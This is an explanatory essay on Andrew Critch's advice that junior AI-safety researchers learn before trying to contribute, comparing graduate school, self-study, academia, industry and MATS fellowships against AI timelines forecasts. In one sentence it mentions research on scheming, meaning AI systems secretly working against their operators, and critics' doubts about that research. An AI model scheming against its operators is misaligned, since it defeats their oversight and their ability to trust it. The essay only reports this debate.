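Critch wants researchers to check whether their work helps with safety, but he excuses beginners from this. In the last part of *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, he advises them to use graduate school to study whatever helps them understand safety. Once they can do research that others in the field might find insightful, he says they should start doing it and thinking about its effect on society.

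Critch separates the steps because what a person needs to learn can be quite different from what the field needs. Suppose a student doesn't understand why neural networks make confident mistakes, and spends three months reproducing an old experiment on the subject. The field gains nothing, since the result is already published, but she may need those months to follow later papers on the topic. Critch thinks her own understanding is reason enough to do the project. If she had to defend it as safety research, she would probably either invent a reason or drop it.

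The "consume" and "produce" modes differ in whom the work is for. The names are slightly misleading, because a student in consume mode can still write code, run experiments and publish papers. Critch expects the change from consume to produce to be gradual and gives no test for when someone is ready to make it.

### Critch's other advice on learning

Critch had already defended graduate school in *Deliberate Grad School* (2015), a reply to friends who thought that people who want to do good should skip it and teach themselves. He agreed that a PhD wouldn't make anyone do good, but thought a self-driven student could use one well. He recommended subjects like mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science, which leave a lot of free time once a student has passed the qualifying exams. Laboratory work in biology or chemistry takes up time that even a clever student can't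 reduce.

Critch used his free time to help found CFAR and to attend talks on neuroscience and cognitive science. He also learned by watching other researchers work. From his supervisor, for example, he learned that passing rough drafts back and forth with a co-author was a much faster way to finish a paper than agonising over each revision. Teaching calculus to students who weren't very interested was good practice for presenting AI safety to sceptical audiences.

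He also warned students not to assume that they would stay in academia. Professors run graduate schools, so becoming a professor looks like the natural next step, and students drift towards topics fashionable enough to get them a postdoc. Critch suspected that he would have done more valuable work during his PhD if he had decided in advance not to take a typical postdoc. He added that graduate school "still isn't for everyone, and far from it", a caution missing from the 2018 post.

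In 2020, Critch put numbers on the gap between learning and contributing. He scored ten areas of AI research out of 10, once for how much contributing to them would help prevent an existential catastrophe, and once for how much they would teach someone who worries about one. Five of the ten show the pattern:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (theory of what agents are and how they decide) | 3 | 8 |
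| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 |

Critch gave agent foundations the top educational score because he thought it did the best job of questioning faulty assumptions about safety. But he didn't think every contribution to it would help, since a better theory of decisions could also help advertisers control public opinion. Across all ten areas, the correlation between the educational and usefulness scores is only about 0.1, so an area's usefulness is almost no guide to how much a student would learn there. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective", but they show that he took the distinction between learning and usefulness seriously. A student who followed them might spend two years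 on agent foundations and then move to accountability, and an adviser who saw only the first two years would think the student had picked the wrong field.

### Quit your job or go to graduate school?

A few months before the 2018 post, Critch seemed to give quite different advice. In *Taking AI Risk Seriously*, Raymond Arnold recalls asking him what people who wanted to donate to AI safety should do. Critch answered, roughly, that anyone with three years' savings should quit their job, spend the money on themselves, study AI full-time, and work out what to do.

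Arnold said the studying might take six months to two years, and that the extra savings were meant to keep people from worrying about money halfway through. Arnold limited this advice to people who could already direct their own studies and weren't in the middle of equally important plans. The aim was to understand the situation well enough to make good decisions about whatever they did next, not to become AI researchers. Critch told students to take advantage of the time to think that they already had.

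The two pieces of advice mostly suit different people. A 35-year-old with savings and a day job has to buy time to learn, while a 22-year-old with neither can get it from a university. Both should learn before they try to contribute. The two pieces of advice conflict only for someone with savings who wants to become a researcher, and Critch doesn't say which that person should choose. According to Arnold, Critch also thought there might be only ten years left before AI changed the world, and a PhD would take about half of that time.

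In the comments on Arnold's account, one software developer was happy to study without a teacher, but feared getting lost for years in the reading lists and had nobody nearby who would take the subject seriously. A university at least provides the colleagues that people can miss by studying alone, even if those colleagues work on something else.

Another commenter described "a cadre of depressed rationalists in Berkeley" who were trying to follow this sort of advice. Their friends approved, so they came to see themselves as people who cared about AI risk and were doing something relevant, and every failure hurt. This closely resembles the rationalising Critch feared in capabilities jobs. The commenter thought graduate students had a similar problem because they judge themselves and one another by their research.

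### Can people learn research without producing any?

A commenter on the 2018 post agreed that skills matter more than early results, but worried that people who mostly consume material would not practice producing valuable research or even find out whether it suited them. The commenter had known people who absorbed huge amounts of it as students and then got "completely lost" when they had to find and study a new problem.

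Critch's plan partly answers this. He begins the first step with "Learn by doing" and says that a student may learn by producing things of little value to anyone else. A student who follows this advice will therefore practise running experiments and writing up results. She may get less practice at choosing problems that matter to other people, which the second step requires. That skill is hard to learn without sometimes trying to be useful and hearing from others that it didn't work.

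Matthew Graves, who handled much of MIRI's recruiting, gave the software developer advice closer to the commenter's view. He said it is often better to find an interesting open problem and learn the tools it requires than to learn general tools and then look for a problem. He also told people to contact researchers too early rather than too late. His advice is compatible with Critch's first step as long as the student chooses the problem for what she will learn from it. She would also find out sooner if research doesn't suit her.

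Another commenter had the impression that graduate school was a very expensive way to learn. Others replied that it takes more time than money. Almost all good universities in the United States and continental Europe pay their doctoral students, and even in Britain few people in technical fields pay to attend. In the United States the money is usually for teaching or research assistance. A first-year student in Switzerland could earn $40,000 without teaching, though the commenter who gave this figure called it unusually generous.

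The larger cost is the salary that students give up. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the average computer science stipend is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Someone who could get one of those jobs would give up about four times the stipend each year, or about 20 years' worth of stipends over a five-year PhD.

### Safety research moves out of universities

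Critch assumed that universities were good places to learn about AI. In 2021 David Krueger, who had just got a tenure-track job at Cambridge, argued that they were also good places to work on safety. In *AI x-risk reduction*, he guessed that an academic could train about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. He also thought academics could speak more freely and that people would trust them more.

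Krueger admitted that this depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. He thought academia would look like clearly the best choice within five to ten years, and agreed with a commenter that for someone just starting a PhD, it would be more like 10 to 15.

Some readers doubted that training people directly was the best way to grow the field. One expected good research to attract more newcomers by giving them problems to work on, and noted that they could get mentoring from ordinary PhD programmes. This fits Critch's plan, which doesn't require a supervisor who works on safety. Another reader pointed out that nearly all the important recent work on language had come from industry, so a safety-minded professor might contribute mainly by training students for companies.

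The argument continued under *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a forum post calling for more peer-reviewed papers and academic careers. A critic replied that academia might solve alignment in 100 years when the world needs it in ten, and that the pressure to publish pushes people towards quick problems with current systems. One defender guessed that doctoral students get better mentoring than people who work alone or at nonprofits, but mostly work on irrelevant problems. If so, academia is a poor place to do safety research, but graduate school could still be a good first step, as Critch advises, provided that the students eventually move on.

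By 2024, people on LessWrong were arguing about whether universities would train most AI safety researchers. One commenter thought only universities could produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years, while another offered to bet that AI companies would train many more. Critch's advice was still in use in January 2025, when the guide to doing a PhD in AI safety repeated, almost word for word, his sentence about doing things because they help one's own understanding.

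Transformer reports that AI companies and nonprofits are doing a growing share of safety research. Training a leading model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, which no university department can afford. Academic publishing is also too slow for people who expect AI to match humans within a few years. Philanthropists have helped pay for research outside academia. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that also supports Transformer, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, some of them at universities.

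Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. But students haven't abandoned universities. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said safety had become a "super, super hot topic" there.

Transformer argues that the field lost outside scrutiny and public trust when it moved. Its researchers often share friends, funders and offices, so they can mistake agreement within the group for evidence. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore academic conferences and rediscover existing methods. Other critics compare studies of scheming (AI systems secretly working against their operators) to ape language research 50 years ago, in which scientists saw what they hoped to see.

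These losses matter for learning as well as for the field's reputation. A student whose supervisor has never heard the standard arguments about AI risk will have to explain them to someone who might not accept them, and may discover that she doesn't fully understand them. She is less likely to discover this in an office where everyone already agrees.

### Do fellowships replace a PhD?

MATS offers a much shorter way into the field. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and money for computing. Many other programmes now exist, and most of those in Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) say they don't require a PhD or previous publications.

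In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, in a job, in an internship or independently, and 68% had published some, most often as a LessWrong post. Only 20% had a PhD. People who have left the field are probably less likely to reply. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing alignment research, the share of all alumni doing it would be about 36%.

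The latest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is harder to interpret. MATS received 123 replies, analysed 106, and gave no response rate. It later counted 446 fellows, which suggests that very roughly a quarter to a third of them replied. Going by its figures for each cohort, about 64% of the 106 had published something since the programme. The rates were lower among recent fellows, who had had less time to publish. The figures on employers aren't consistent enough to use. MATS warns that the sample is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

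Neither survey has a comparison group, so they can't show how many of these people would have gone into safety research anyway. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who just missed getting in.

Critch's case for graduate school rests on learning, which alumni cited as a benefit only slightly more often than a stronger CV. Thirty-two of the 106 credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections, and 21 with a reference from their mentor.

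A fellowship also can't teach most of what a PhD teaches, because applicants need much of it to get in. MATS made offers to about 120 of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for its summer 2026 programme, or about one in 18. For experimental research, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, and programming, machine-learning engineering and mathematics made up another 35%. Successful applicants have often already spent years learning, at university or at work.

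For people who have, the fellowship can replace a PhD, as the large share of alumni without one suggests. For others, it leads into one. MATS found that of 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension of the spring 2024 programme, 22% were pursuing a PhD by that December and 17% had not yet found work. Some fellows come from a PhD and go back to it, including one who returned to Imperial College hoping to turn an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project. Another put a PhD on hold to join Anthropic's safety research.

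### Is there still time for a PhD?

Critch's own PhD at Berkeley took five years. Someone who applies this winter would start in autumn 2027 and, at the same pace, finish in 2032.

By then AI may have overtaken human researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI down substantially. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They base this forecast mainly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

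The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. AI could master AI research long before it masters law or accounting, so the two forecasts conflict less than the dates suggest. The panel also answered in the spring, months before METR's estimate.

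If the later dates are right, a student who finishes in 2032 will have 15 to 18 years to contribute, and Critch's plan still makes sense. But the work will change along the way. The same panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, halfway through the PhD, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Learning skills that AI will soon have is a poor use of the first few years.

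If Lifland and colleagues are right, the plan fails for anyone starting now. The student would still be settling in when AI passed the best people in the field, and would reach the second step five years too late. Their definition doesn't imply that people become useless at once, since it compares AI with researchers working without AI. But people who already know the field well are likely to stay useful longest. A newcomer who believes this forecast would do better to look for a useful way to apply the skills they have.

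Most people should be unsure which forecast to believe, so it helps to try a rough calculation of the kind Critch recommends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two cases are equally likely:

- **Slow case:** a PhD graduate works from 2032 to 2047 and produces one unit of useful research a year, 15 in total. Someone who takes a fellowship instead works from 2027 but produces half as much each year, 10 in total.
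- **Fast case:** the PhD student contributes nothing in time, and the fellow gets one year of work, worth half a unit.

On average the PhD yields 7.5 units and the fellowship 5.25. The fellowship is better only if a year of work just before AI overtakes human researchers is worth more than ten ordinary years. It could be, if people decide how to control such systems during that year. The result also depends heavily on how much the PhD improves someone's work. If the fellow produces three quarters as much each year as the PhD graduate, instead of half, the two paths are equal in the slow case and the fellowship has the higher average.

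The calculation is a little unfair to the PhD because it assumes that the student stays all five years. She can leave if AI advances as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, as the fellow who joined Anthropic did, and would then have lost a year or two of higher pay. Graduate school is much less risky for someone prepared to leave than for someone who would feel obliged to finish.

The timing was better for the juniors who read Critch's post when it came out. Someone who applied in the winter of 2018 and began the following autumn would have finished around 2024, with about three years left to contribute even under the short forecast.
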